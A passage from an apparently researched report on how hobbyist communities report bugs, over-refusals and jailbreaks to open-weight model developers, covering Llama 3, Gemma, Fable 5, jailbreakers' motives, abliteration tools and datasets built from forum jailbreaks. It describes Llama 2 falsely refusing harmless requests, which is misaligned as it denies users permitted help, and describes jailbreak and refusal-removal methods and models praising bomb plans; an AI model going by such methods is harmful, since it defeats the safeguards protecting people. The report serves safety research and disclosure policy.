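| Wishes for the next Gemma, including looser filters | r/LocalLLaMA, at the request of a Google employee | added longer context and more languages, without mentioning filters | better quality |
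| Faults in how Gemma 4's conversations are laid out | Hugging Face and a user's own page | fixed similar faults without crediting the user | better quality |
| Gemma 4 12B gets stuck repeating one word | Hugging Face | asked for more data | no fix reported in the thread |

### Fewer needless refusals in Llama 3

Meta has publicly linked a change in its models' refusals to complaints from the people who use them. In its account of Llama 3, released in April 2024, Meta wrote that people building with its models had told it Llama 2 sometimes refused innocuous prompts, such as a question about how to kill a computer program. Meta explained that language models tend to over-generalise.

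Meta responded by adding fine-tuning examples with high-quality answers to prompts where a small difference in wording matters, so that the model could learn to recognise the difference. Meta reports that Llama 3 is "significantly less likely to falsely refuse" than Llama 2.

Other people noticed the change quickly. Ollama, which makes a program for running local models, published *Llama 3 is not very censored* on 19 April 2024. It puts Llama 3's false refusals at less than a third of Llama 2's and compares small versions of the two models on prompts such as a request for help killing time at the airport. Such examples make the improvement easy to see, but measuring its size would take a large, fixed set of prompts.

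When Meta released Llama 2, it put the rate of false refusals at about 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. The LessWrong post *llama we doing this again* called such a low rate absurd, and a reader replied that Meta had claimed it only for one set of prompts, which it used to measure helpfulness. Both could have a point, because if few of the prompts in a test contain alarming words, a model can do very well on it and still refuse many of the prompts that do. A programmer who asks about killing processes every day would get false refusals far more often than Meta's figure suggests. Users without any special skill can help a developer find such faults by asking for things it didn't think to test.

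Meta doesn't name the people who complained, so we can't tell how many were hobbyists and how many were companies building products. Meta also has a commercial interest in appearing to listen. Still, few forum threads come with a statement from the developer that it changed a model because of feedback.

The change reduced refusals, but it didn't necessarily make the model less safe, because Meta still wanted Llama 3 to refuse the question about the neighbour. It might even have helped safety a little, since someone who only wants a gory scene for a novel has less reason to download an uncensored model if the original will write it. But uncensored models kept appearing in large numbers after April 2024, so fixing the most foolish refusals didn't remove the demand for them. People who object to filters on principle would want an uncensored copy of any model that still refuses something.

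The correction came only with the new model, so existing copies of Llama 2 kept refusing the same harmless questions.

### Eight errors in Gemma

The most detailed case concerns the programs used to run Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, rather than the models' refusals. Several programs could run the first Gemma, each using the model's weights to calculate its text. If a program does a step of that calculation differently from the software Google used in training, the model performs worse, usually without an error message.

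Daniel Han, who runs the fine-tuning software project Unsloth with Michael Han, compared five of these programs in early 2024 and found eight problems. The two published a list on 6 March in *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024). Daniel Han also posted the findings on X and on Reddit's machine-learning forum, with code that let others check them.

One of the errors affected how a model represents word order. Each token in a text has a position number, and some programs stored these numbers in a compact format that keeps only eight binary digits. Between 4,096 and 8,192, that format can represent only multiples of 32, so positions 8,190 and 8,191, along with those just before them, were all rounded to 8,192. The model lost the exact positions of words towards the end of a long document, and Han found that this ruined fine-tuning on very long texts.

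Another error involved a mathematical function called GELU. Google had trained Gemma with an approximate version of it, while most other programs used the exact version. According to AI Engineer's account of a 2024 talk by Han, the exact version is wrong for these weights. The weights had adapted to the approximation, so switching to the exact version made the model slightly worse.

Han also showed that his changes together reduced a measure of the numerical error from about 10,000 to about 100, mostly because of improvements on long texts. The list also included at least one minor item, an apparent typing mistake in Google's technical report.

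A member of Google's Gemma team responded in *Dont download, google scuttled this model*, a discussion on Gemma's Hugging Face page. They praised Han's work and said that they had been in touch with him for several weeks and that the team had been pushing fixes for everything he had found. They added that the problems mainly affected fine-tuning, and that most made no difference to people who simply ran Google's finished models. The warning against downloading the model was therefore an overreaction, at least for ordinary users.

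This report met all four conditions for useful scrutiny. The fixes were easier to get to users than is usual for open-weight models because the errors were in the software, not the weights. Hugging Face had already included the correction for word positions in a numbered release of its library by the time Han posted on Reddit. Users who updated the library got better performance from the same Gemma model file.

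Han's work also led to a lasting relationship with Google. Unsloth later supplied two fixes to Google's official code for Gemma 2, and when Gemma 3 came out, Unsloth thanked the Gemma team for collaborating with it and featuring it in the launch announcement. Developers presumably respond faster to an outsider with a record of accurate reports than to a stranger. But Han differed from the typical member of a hobbyist forum. He had the skill to compare five programs line by line, and errors in Gemma made his own product, Unsloth's fine-tuning software, work badly.

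The same two people found errors in Microsoft's Phi-4. Willison writes in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that he had noticed stray end markers in the model's answers during his own experiments but hadn't known the cause. The Hans traced them to a mistake in Microsoft's tokenizer definition, which controls how the software splits text into tokens, and found a smaller mistake in a formatting file. Torvalds similarly told Raymond that the person who notices a problem is often not the one who understands it. The Hans then published corrected copies of Phi-4 on Hugging Face, so users didn't have to wait for Microsoft to correct its own files. Willison doesn't say whether it did. The freedom to publish altered copies lets people share repairs as well as uncensored models.

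### The wish list for Gemma

Developers sometimes ask these communities for suggestions. Before Gemma 3 came out, a Google employee asked r/LocalLLaMA what its members wanted from the next model. Lee and colleagues report that members asked for looser filters and better multilingual support. *Open models wishlist*, a set of unsigned notes on the thread that seems to come from the same coding work, attributes 55 of the 87 suggestions for future releases to this one post. Members evidently offer many suggestions when asked by someone who can act on them, but the other threads in the sample contained far fewer.

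Most of the wishes were about usefulness. Members wanted more languages and more knowledge of their cultures, fewer literary clichés, conversations with several characters at once, more reliable use of external tools, and context windows of up to a million tokens. Some also wanted a model that, when compressed to five bits per parameter, would fit on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

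One member suggested that Google have someone spend a day or two before each release writing and testing support for the community's software. Otherwise, the member said, people look for a compressed copy on the first day, find that it doesn't exist or doesn't work, and lose interest before the overworked volunteers can fix the problem. Lee and colleagues recommend much the same to all developers.

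Google released Gemma 3 on 12 March 2025. Google's announcement, *Introducing Gemma 3* (Sanseviero and Schmid, 2025), said the company had added the features the community requested most, such as longer context and image processing. Gemma 3 could handle 128,000 tokens and more than 140 languages, and Google had redesigned its tokenizer to support those languages better. It could also call external tools. It used the same conversation format for text as Gemma 2, so existing software needed no update for text conversations.

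This matches several of the wishes, but the thread may not have caused any of it. Sanseviero and Schmid mention only community feedback in general, and developers were adding longer context and more languages to many models at the time. The largest Gemma 3 would fit on the card that members had in mind, since its 27 billion parameters take up about 17 gigabytes at five bits each. That size is certainly not a response to the thread, because Gemma 2 already came in it. The thread is good evidence that someone at Google wanted to know what hobbyists thought, but weaker evidence that their answers changed the model.

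There is no sign that Google acted on the request for looser filters. Some members suspected that Google was removing questionable material from the data for the main training run and argued that developers shouldn't filter at that stage. Another wanted a button that would let an adult accept full legal responsibility and turn off all censorship. It is hard to see how Google could have agreed to that in an open-weight model, since it couldn't prevent anyone else from using the button. Sanseviero and Schmid don't mention filters on the model's text, although they do announce a separate model for detecting unsafe images.

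Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the Hugging Face documentation for the 2026 model, claims major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety while "keeping unjustified refusals low". It gives no figures for either claim. It describes work with internal safety teams and a range of automated and human tests, but doesn't mention reports from users. If Gemma did become stricter about harmful requests, nothing in the documentation suggests that hobbyists were responsible, and the hobbyists whose wishes are on record had asked for it to be less strict.

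At least one user disagrees about the refusals. In *Gemma 4 IT EXCESSIVE safety brainwashing*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone who had tried three of the smaller models complained that safety came up in the models' written reasoning for nearly every prompt, even basic ones. The user found Google's hosted Gemini models less restrictive. Google and the user could both be right, because a model can reason about safety constantly and still answer. But the post doesn't include any harmless prompt that Gemma refused, which makes it much harder to act on than a complaint about killing a computer program.

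### Template repairs and a stubborn loop

Gemma 4's users had more success with a different kind of problem, errors in the chat template. Conversational models depend on this small file to arrange the messages, mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and show where the results of external tools go. If the template is wrong, the model receives a slightly garbled conversation. Like the errors in the first Gemma, these can be fixed without retraining the model.

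A revision of Gemma 4's template corrected several such faults, including mishandled empty values and turn markers that were sometimes unbalanced. In the Hugging Face discussion of the change, a user pointed out that he had already published a corrected template and that Google's four listed bug fixes matched the ones he had described. He offered to change the licence so that Google could use his version. When asked which template was better, he leaned towards Google's because Google had designed the model.

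The summary of the change doesn't mention him, and he didn't claim that Google had copied him. Google may have read his version, or its staff may have found the same faults independently, as people often do when a bug is easy to trigger.

Google also announced a wider update to Gemma 4. According to The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs*, the update fixed faults in tool use and reduced the number of answers that stopped too early. On Google's tests, the 31-billion-parameter model gained 10.1 points on customer-service tasks in telecommunications, but only 0.4 on a more general test of tool use. Users objected that Google had kept the name Gemma 4 rather than calling the update 4.1. If two people have different files under the same name, one may be unable to reproduce a bug the other reports.

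Compressed copies of a model often have the template built in, so anyone who downloaded one before the update keeps the old template until they replace the template or get a new copy.

In another Hugging Face discussion, Georgi Gerganov, a developer of llama.cpp, reported that the template inserted a line break after the model's reasoning that the model hadn't written. Programs that run models save their work on a conversation and reuse it as long as the text stays the same. The extra line break changed the text, so the program had to process part of the conversation again, which can take a long time if the model has been reading large files. Gerganov found that removing the line break made long conversations considerably faster.

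Luciano Martins, who had worked on the new template, replied that he had already tried this and that it had made the model more than 7 per cent worse on tests that combined reasoning with tool use. Gerganov then posted a short test that anyone could run, compared Gemma with a Qwen model that did write the line break, and acknowledged that the fault might be in llama.cpp. The discussion doesn't reach a solution. As with the GELU function, what looks like an error to outsiders may match how the model was trained, and only the developer is in a good position to know. But Martins's tests didn't measure the problem that Gerganov saw for users.

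Users put the most work into a fault that nobody seems to have solved. In another Hugging Face thread, *gemma-4-12B-it*, a user reported that this version of Gemma often got stuck when given long instructions and descriptions of ten tools. In three of five attempts, it wrote the word "thought" about a thousand times and never used a tool. A Qwen model completed the same task in all five attempts. The user had ruled out several causes, including the randomness settings, but had tested only a compressed copy of the model and asked whether compression caused the problem. Someone who appears to represent the Gemma team asked for the full prompt and more detailed records.

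A second user then tested the uncompressed weights with a program that others could download. The program tried four templates 48 times each:

| Template | Failed runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 of 48 | 44% |
| Original, without earlier reasoning | 20 of 48 | 42% |
| Google's revision | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Google's revision, with one setting changed | 25 of 48 | 52% |

The test shows that the fault doesn't depend on compressing the weights, which answers the main question about reports from local users. It doesn't completely rule out compression as a cause, because the program still compressed its working data. The second user also used a longer prompt with 89 tools, so the failure rates aren't comparable with the original three in five.

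The second user called the drop from 21 failures to 17 "a real reduction", but a difference of four in 48 runs could easily be chance. The figures are better evidence against a remedy that had circulated earlier. *Chat template may re-inject prior-turn reasoning during multi-turn tool use*, an automated report on another Gemma 4 model's page, attributed such loops to the template showing the model its earlier reasoning. Removing that reasoning had cut the loops from four in 12 runs to none on a modified model, but it made almost no difference on the official 12-billion-parameter model.

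### Why bugs travel further than safety flaws

These reports resemble good bug reports for any software. The users described precisely what went wrong, often included a test that the developer could run within minutes, and sometimes proposed a repair. Fixing a problem like a repetition loop improves the model for users and the developer's own reputation. Most of the successful repairs were small changes to software or templates, which the developer could check against its existing tests and publish without changing the weights.

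A model's willingness to answer dangerous questions is usually in its weights, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Zingg and colleagues' objections to patching models apply fully to this kind of flaw, whereas the people who repaired Gemma's software avoided the most serious ones. Over-refusal is also in the weights, and Meta dealt with it only by training a new model.

Evidence of over-refusal is much easier to share than evidence that a model gives dangerous answers. A user can post a harmless question and the model's refusal, and any reader can see what is wrong. Someone who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon can't responsibly post the answer, and may not know whether it is correct. They would have to report it privately, which means finding a contact at the developer, or post a description so vague that nobody can check it.

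Few of these users had a reason to look for such flaws, and the notes on the Gemma thread mention no one who wanted a model that refuses more.

Developers may also see little to act on when someone publishes an uncensored copy of a model, because they expect this once they release the weights. They don't necessarily test for it, though. Google DeepMind, for example, tested Gemma 4 without separate safety filters but with the model's own refusals intact.

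A developer could learn from an uncensored copy of its model if the copy's maker also reported how much effort it took to remove the refusals and what the altered model could then do, since the upload alone doesn't provide this information. If removing the refusals was much harder than usual, as Sokhansanj suspects of Microsoft's Phi models, other developers could try training their models the same way. If the altered model gave expert help that earlier models couldn't, the developer might decide not to release the next one openly.

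### Missing reports

These cases can't show how often developers respond, because successful reports are probably easier to find than ignored ones. A successful report tends to leave a public trail, such as a reply from the company, a changed file or thanks in an announcement. An ignored report may be one unanswered post with a vague title, and its author has little reason to write about it again.

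Four of the five cases also concern Google's Gemma. Members of its team answer questions on Hugging Face and ask for ideas on Reddit, which makes their responses unusually easy to trace. Other developers may ignore users more often, or they may respond privately.

The bias can also run the other way, because a developer can learn from a forum without saying so. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 post in which Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, wrote that he trusted only two sources of evaluations for language models, one of them the comments on r/LocalLLaMA. If engineers at other companies read the forum the same way, it could influence their models without any formal report.

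Private reports of safety flaws are especially likely to go unrecorded. A hobbyist who warned a developer about a model's dangerous advice might agree to say nothing publicly, and the developer might strengthen the next release without explaining why. Five cases are too few to rule this out. A convincing example of a developer acting on a safety report would need a dated report from someone outside the company, an acknowledgement from the developer, and a later release that refused a request the earlier one had answered. For over-refusal, Meta's statement about Llama 3 provides the acknowledgement and the later release, but not the original reports.

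## Why independent jailbreakers publish or report

A hobbyist who gets past a model's refusals can tell the developer, tell everyone or keep quiet. Some companies now invite, and sometimes pay for, reports about their hosted models, and they can block a new jailbreak within weeks. A private report about a local model achieves much less, because the developer can't repair the copies people already have. Some well-known jailbreakers and toolmakers also think the refusals themselves are the flaw, so they don't much want to help strengthen them.

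### What they say about their work

Alex Albert was a 22-year-old computer science student when Fortune (2023) wrote about his jailbreaks for ChatGPT. He saw its refusals as a puzzle to solve, much like the interviewees who told Inie and colleagues that they attacked models for fun. Someone with this motive has no particular quarrel with the developer and may be happy to explain the jailbreak to them, especially if the fix creates a new puzzle.

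The anonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator has a quarrel with developers and publishes prompts for anyone to reuse. According to VentureBeat, people could copy one of these into ChatGPT to get explicit lyrics or an attempted diagnosis from an X-ray, until OpenAI blocked the prompt.

Pliny and a collaborator, John V, discussed their reasons in Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast episode from December 2025. They had turned down work for companies, and Pliny had sat out a $30,000 bounty that Anthropic offered for jailbreaks. They complained about the contest's faulty interface, judging errors and changes to what counted as success, and they wanted its data to be open. Both belong to BT6, a group of 28 hackers that is interested only in projects whose data it can publish.

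Some independent jailbreakers call guardrails "security theater". They think locking down one model is futile when open models are close behind, and that the useful work is securing the systems around a model and preventing harm in the physical world. They keep their own identities private, and the podcast they appeared on altered their voices.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the tool that automates abliteration, speaks under his own name. In an NPR interview carried by WXXI News, he compared AI to a search engine and said that criminals use it because models are tools. He objected to a "very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable, which he said creates a stifling intellectual climate. He publishes the tool and is working to keep it available in case hubs such as Hugging Face take abliterated models down. Someone with these views has no flaw to report to a developer,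 because the tool already does what he thinks needs doing.

The comparison with a search engine is weaker than it seems, because a search engine might return the same facts but wouldn't keep an isolated person company and urge them on. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism consortium, told NPR that he worried less about the information in an altered model's answers than about its encouragement. Some of these models respond to a user's plan to build a bomb with cheerful praise.

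Weidmann's stronger argument is that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their position forever. The imbalance is real, since developers can use their own models without the restrictions placed on the public. But removing refusals from open-weight models only partly corrects it, because the strongest models are closed and his tool needs access to the weights.

### Credit and payment

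Publishing gives the finder a dated record that other people can check, which a confidential report does not. This matters to jailbreakers who think that others get the credit for their ideas. Pliny and John V say that hackers knew about multi-message attacks years before academics "discovered" them. Latent Space credits Pliny with predicting a method 11 months before attackers used it to turn Claude against real targets.

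Jailbreakers get credit for longer when they work on downloaded weights. A jailbreak for a hosted model is only of historical interest once the company blocks it, but people can keep downloading an uncensored model under its maker's name.

Money is the main thing companies can offer in return for confidentiality. Anthropic runs a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks of its best-protected models through HackerOne, a company that handles reports of flaws. A universal jailbreak works for almost any forbidden request. The programme is also meant to give people one legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public. In June 2026, Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that might make Fable 5 useful in cyberattacks.

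Most of what hobbyists find would not qualify for either programme. A prompt that gets one gory scene out of a model is far from universal and has nothing to do with hacking. Both programmes also cover only models that Anthropic hosts. People can earn some money by altering open-weight models, but for removing safeguards. One company, for example, commissioned a new uncensored model from a popular maker.

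### Legal risk

People who jailbreak a hosted model usually break its terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others all prohibited such attacks, even when the aim was to make a model safer. The companies could close the tester's account or sue. American law gives them at least two possible grounds for suing, a statute against unauthorised access to computers and another against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works.

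The more immediate risk is losing an account. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or explanation, who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. The company gave suspended users no refund, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it also blocked their credit cards and email addresses. Hobbyists have to pay this cost themselves, without a university that might absorb it.

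Local models largely avoid this problem. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers liked Meta's Llama models partly because they could test them on their own machines without risking an account. Some legal risk remains, since Meta reserved the right to withdraw a user's permission to use Llama 2, and producing certain content is a crime in some countries regardless of who does it or why. But the developer can't see the test. A hobbyist who writes to the developer gives up that protection by revealing who ran the test and what they asked for. Anyone unsure of the law may find it safer to post under a pseudonym.

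Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer two protections to people who test models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue. Under a technical safe harbour, they would promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts and to restore any suspended by mistake. In return, testers would report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

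The legal promise would suit hobbyists well, because it depends on how testers behave, not on who employs them. One way to deliver the technical promise would be for universities and non-profits to approve testers in advance. That might not suit hobbyists, since someone with no connection to such an institution could struggle to find a sponsor. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers without contacts at a company may already get no reply when they apply to its access programme.

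Their other suggestion, an appeals process for suspended accounts, is more open to outsiders. But a tester who appeals has to show what they were doing, and most of the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed kept no organised records. A hobbyist who wanted this protection would have to start keeping them, as a professional would.

Companies have adopted parts of the idea. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear, and the word "academic" offers little reassurance to someone testing models at home. Anthropic's HackerOne programmes give outsiders an authorised route for particular kinds of jailbreak. The much broader 2024 proposal would have protected tests of any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids.

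### The chance of a fix

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Pliny announced on X that they had "liberated" the model. They posted screenshots of answers on subjects such as explosives and hacking, and of what they said were the model's internal instructions. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. Anthropic said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained publicly available general information.

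Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of Amazon's report and imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic then suspended the model for everyone. By 30 June the company had trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before.

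Amazon is one of Anthropic's partners, and the government had already acted, so Anthropic's fix doesn't show that reporting a finding, as Amazon did, works better than publishing it, as Pliny did. Anthropic considered Amazon's technique minor because several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. A hobbyist who reported something equally minor would probably have waited longer than 18 days.

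Anthropic also had an interest in playing down Pliny's claim, and SecurityWeek doesn't describe any independent check of the screenshots. Still, the company's explanation is plausible, because Fable 5 passes some sensitive requests to an older model and an outsider could easily mistake that model's answer for Fable 5's. Longpre and colleagues described a similar problem in 2024. Testers of closed systems couldn't tell whether a refusal came from the model, a filter or the user interface, whereas people who test local models know which file produced an answer.

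According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic also said in its defence that Pliny had only coaxed Fable 5 past its conversational refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, and that the classifiers guarding against the worst dangers were still working. Users can switch off a local model's filters, so its refusals are often the only safeguard left. A jailbreak that Anthropic considers routine for Fable 5 could therefore defeat every protection a local model has.

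The case for waiting 90 days before publishing a jailbreak is also weaker for local models, because the copies people have already downloaded will be just as vulnerable afterward. Waiting can still help if the same prompt works on a hosted model, which its provider can fix, but a hobbyist who has tried the prompt on only one local model won't know whether it does.

Companies have no agreed standard for deciding which reports deserve a quick response. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and has asked for outside criticism. The draft rates a jailbreak on four points: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily other people can find it. The last point makes a jailbreak's rating more severe once it is widely available online. That makes sense as a measure of danger,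 but it also means someone with an unanswered report could make it more urgent by publishing the jailbreak.

### The case for publishing

A company that receives a private report can dispute it, delay the fix or say nothing more about it. If the finder publishes, other people can repeat the test and judge for themselves, and the company can't hide the result. Publishing also saves others from rediscovering the same weakness. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers who were unsure of the rules sometimes shared their results only with close contacts, which made the work harder to reproduce and delayed disclosure.

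The best evidence for this view comes from tests by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four hosted models, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area.

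| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert-guided search | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Without published techniques, FAR.AI could not have made this comparison, and customers and governments would have had to rely more on what each company said about itself. The results also count against Pliny and John V's claim that guardrails are only theatre, because two of the models withstood every combination. A determined expert with a new technique might still get through. The announcement doesn't say how many of the techniques came from hobbyists rather than academic papers.

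### The case against publishing

Anyone can use a jailbreak as soon as someone posts it, whereas a defence takes weeks or never comes. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* also supports this objection, because its researchers cheaply broke two leading models with already public techniques. Random search without human guidance found dozens of universal jailbreaks for Grok. Someone refused by Fable 5 could take the same request to another company's model.

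Expert guidance, however, raised the success rate on Grok from about 6 per cent of combinations to 77 per cent, so a list of public techniques is much more useful to someone who already knows how to combine them. Secrecy might also have come too late to protect Grok and Gemini. Their developers could read about the same techniques as everyone else, and other companies had already built defences against them.

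People who want to cause harm can also use altered open-weight models instead of jailbreaks. WXXI News reports that someone on a cybercrime forum wanted help getting round a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another user recommended Weidmann's tool, which its developer had published for anyone to use. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an uncensored model to research how much explosive it would take to destroy a building. Neither case shows that the model's answers were correct or that a scam or an attack followed. Both are reasons to worry about open publication, but they don't show how much it adds to the harm such people could do anyway.

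The choice between publishing and reporting seems to depend mostly on whether anyone can still act on the finding. A new way past a hosted model's classifiers is worth reporting privately first, because the company can block it for every user and an early post would mainly help attackers. Publishing is easier to defend when a company has ignored a report or failed to protect its model against a well-known technique. Publishing or reporting one more jailbreak for a local model makes little difference when uncensored copies already exist. A hobbyist who discovers that a new open-weight model gives unusually expert help with a weapon has a much harder decision, because nobody can withdraw the model and publishing the details would tell people which one to download.

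## Defences that researchers built from community material

A jailbreak that someone posts on a forum can lead to a defence even if nobody reports it to a developer. Researchers collect such posts, along with records of ordinary chats, and use them to build filters or to train models to refuse more reliably. Since 2025, they have also designed ways to make open-weight models resist abliteration, and some test these against a hobbyist's tool. It is unclear whether the resulting defences reach the models people download.

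### How posts become data

Red-teaming datasets are collections of prompts that researchers use to find where a model fails. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse these datasets. A common reason for starting was seeing users get past a model's safeguards and share the conversations online. One participant became interested after reading Reddit posts in which ChatGPT had given detailed answers about robbery. Another noticed anonymous forum users discussing how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot, and the participant's team collected the discussions as data, possibly without the users' knowledge.

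Alvarado Garcia and colleagues don't say how many of the 22 interviewees started this way. Fifteen were doctoral students, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part. The interviews are therefore better evidence about academic datasets than about what companies do with forum posts.

These datasets also leave out some of what hobbyists notice. Nineteen of the participants worked only with single prompts, although several thought good red-teaming should include longer conversations. A roleplay user's discovery that a character turns manipulative after 40 messages doesn't fit in a single prompt. Academic incentives may not help either. One participant said rewriting prompts contributes little technically and that he preferred to improve training methods.

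### Training on users' tactics

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) turned users' jailbreaks into a large public safety-training dataset. They took the jailbreaks from two public collections of chatbot conversations, not from forums, and nobody had asked the users to attack the chatbots.

The researchers selected one-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged. They gave the messages to a model with light safety training and kept about 16,850 that produced a harmful answer. After reading about 200 of these, they identified 35 tactics. They then used GPT-4 to search all the messages for these tactics and new ones. It found about 105,000 examples, which the researchers grouped by similarity into 5,688 distinct tactics.

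For comparison, they ran the same search on 666 jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' forum collection and found 510 distinct tactics. The chat records produced 11 times as many tactics, but from 25 times as many prompts. The average forum jailbreak combined slightly more tactics than the average chat message (6.6 against 6.3), so forums may be just as good a source.

Next, language models rewrote ordinary harmful requests using between two and seven tactics at a time. The dataset therefore contains users' methods, mostly in a machine's words. It has 262,000 prompts with answers, in four parts:

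- about 50,000 direct harmful requests, with refusals;
- about 50,000 harmless requests that sound alarming, with helpful answers;
- about 83,000 harmful requests written as jailbreaks, with refusals;
- about 79,000 harmless requests written as jailbreaks, with helpful answers.

The harmless parts are there to prevent over-refusal. When Jiang and colleagues trained a model on only the two harmful parts, it refused 54 per cent of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. A model trained on all four parts refused fewer than 2 per cent of them.

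The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 300,000 general examples and 200,000 from the new dataset. They compared it with the same model trained on an existing mixture that included some refusals. The new dataset reduced compliance with forum jailbreaks from 50 to 14 per cent, and general ability stayed about the same. On jailbreaks made by the researchers' own method and held back from training, compliance fell from 60 to 2 per cent. The 14 per cent figure is a better guide to how the model would do against real users, because the other test closely resembles the training data.

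A model trained on only the direct requests, harmful and harmless, still complied with 44 per cent of the forum jailbreaks. Much of the improvement therefore came from the jailbreak examples that the researchers built from users' tactics.

Users' tactics also produced more varied jailbreaks. The researchers compared their method, which drew on these tactics, with an earlier one in which a language model repeatedly revises its own attack. Against the open-weight model Vicuna, both methods found at least one working jailbreak for more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. The researchers then gave each method 30 tries to find up to five clearly different jailbreaks for the same request. The average success rate was 88 per cent with users' tactics and 60 per cent with the earlier method. This supports Raymond's argument that different users strain a system in different ways. The variety also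 matters because a developer who blocks one jailbreak still has to deal with the others.

Jiang and colleagues published the dataset and trained seven- and 13-billion-parameter models on it. Other researchers have continued to use it, including in *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026). *WildGuard* (2024), an open tool that detects harmful requests and replies, was also trained partly on real users' chats, which are among its 86,759 training examples. Outsiders can't tell whether a particular forum jailbreak was used to train the most popular open-weight models, because large developers keep their safety-training data private even when they publish the weights. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, models trained on private safety data, such as Llama 3, resisted jailbreaks much better than models trained on public data. Small developers without their own safety data probably have the most to gain from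 the public dataset.

### Keeping a detector up to date

A company that hosts a model can also use a detector, a separate program that checks each message for jailbreaks and can be retrained much more often than the model itself. Detectors become outdated as jailbreaks change, and *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) used community records to measure how quickly this happens.

Most of their jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website run from early 2023 to 2024 by Alex Albert, the student whose puzzles Fortune described. Users uploaded prompts and voted on whether they worked. The researchers recovered 188 saved copies of the site from the Internet Archive and used the votes to estimate which jailbreaks were popular each day. They sampled ten jailbreaks for each day from late February to December 2023, favouring those with many votes or a quickly rising count.

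The researchers added about 900 jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection after filtering its 2,674 distinct prompts. They rejected 1,036 from FlowGPT because these were roleplay scenarios meant to produce explicit content and couldn't be reused for other requests. They rejected hundreds more after reading them. Community labels are evidently too loose to train a detector on directly.

The finished dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month's data, which had human-checked labels, and then left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent over the next nine months.

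The researchers then retrained the detector every week on messages it had labelled itself. It marked each of the week's messages as a jailbreak or harmless, and the researchers treated those labels as correct when they trained the next version. The retrained detector caught 99.7 per cent of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8 per cent for the unchanged detector, when both were set to flag one harmless message in 1,000. Retraining on labels checked by people did no better. The method worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to recognise most of the next week's.

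Even with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, about half of the retrained detector's alarms could be false. If a service received a million messages, 1,000 of which were jailbreaks, the detector would catch 997 of the jailbreaks but also flag 999 harmless messages.

The 99.7 per cent figure is probably higher than the detector would achieve in real use. The JailbreakChat part of the dataset contains about 3,000 examples but only 76 different jailbreaks, each paired with many harmful requests, so the detector processed most of the jailbreaks repeatedly. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers wouldn't change their prompts to avoid detection, although Shen and colleagues had found that small edits could make a blocked jailbreak work again.

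The detector did much worse on two kinds of automated attack that weren't in the dataset, catching only 10 and 14 per cent of the prompts that had produced harmful answers. A second method replaces the original request in a suspicious prompt with ten other harmful ones and checks whether the model answers those too. It caught 51 and 79 per cent. Because this method tests a prompt's effect, it can catch jailbreaks with unfamiliar wording. It takes too much computation to run on every message, but it could flag new jailbreaks for analysts.

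The study also shows how much this kind of research depends on public records. JailbreakChat has closed, and without archived copies its votes would have been lost. Jailbreakers who move to private Discord servers leave much less for researchers to collect. Piet and colleagues do credit some jailbreakers, citing Albert's site and a Reddit post that contains a well-known jailbreak, which they list under its author's username.

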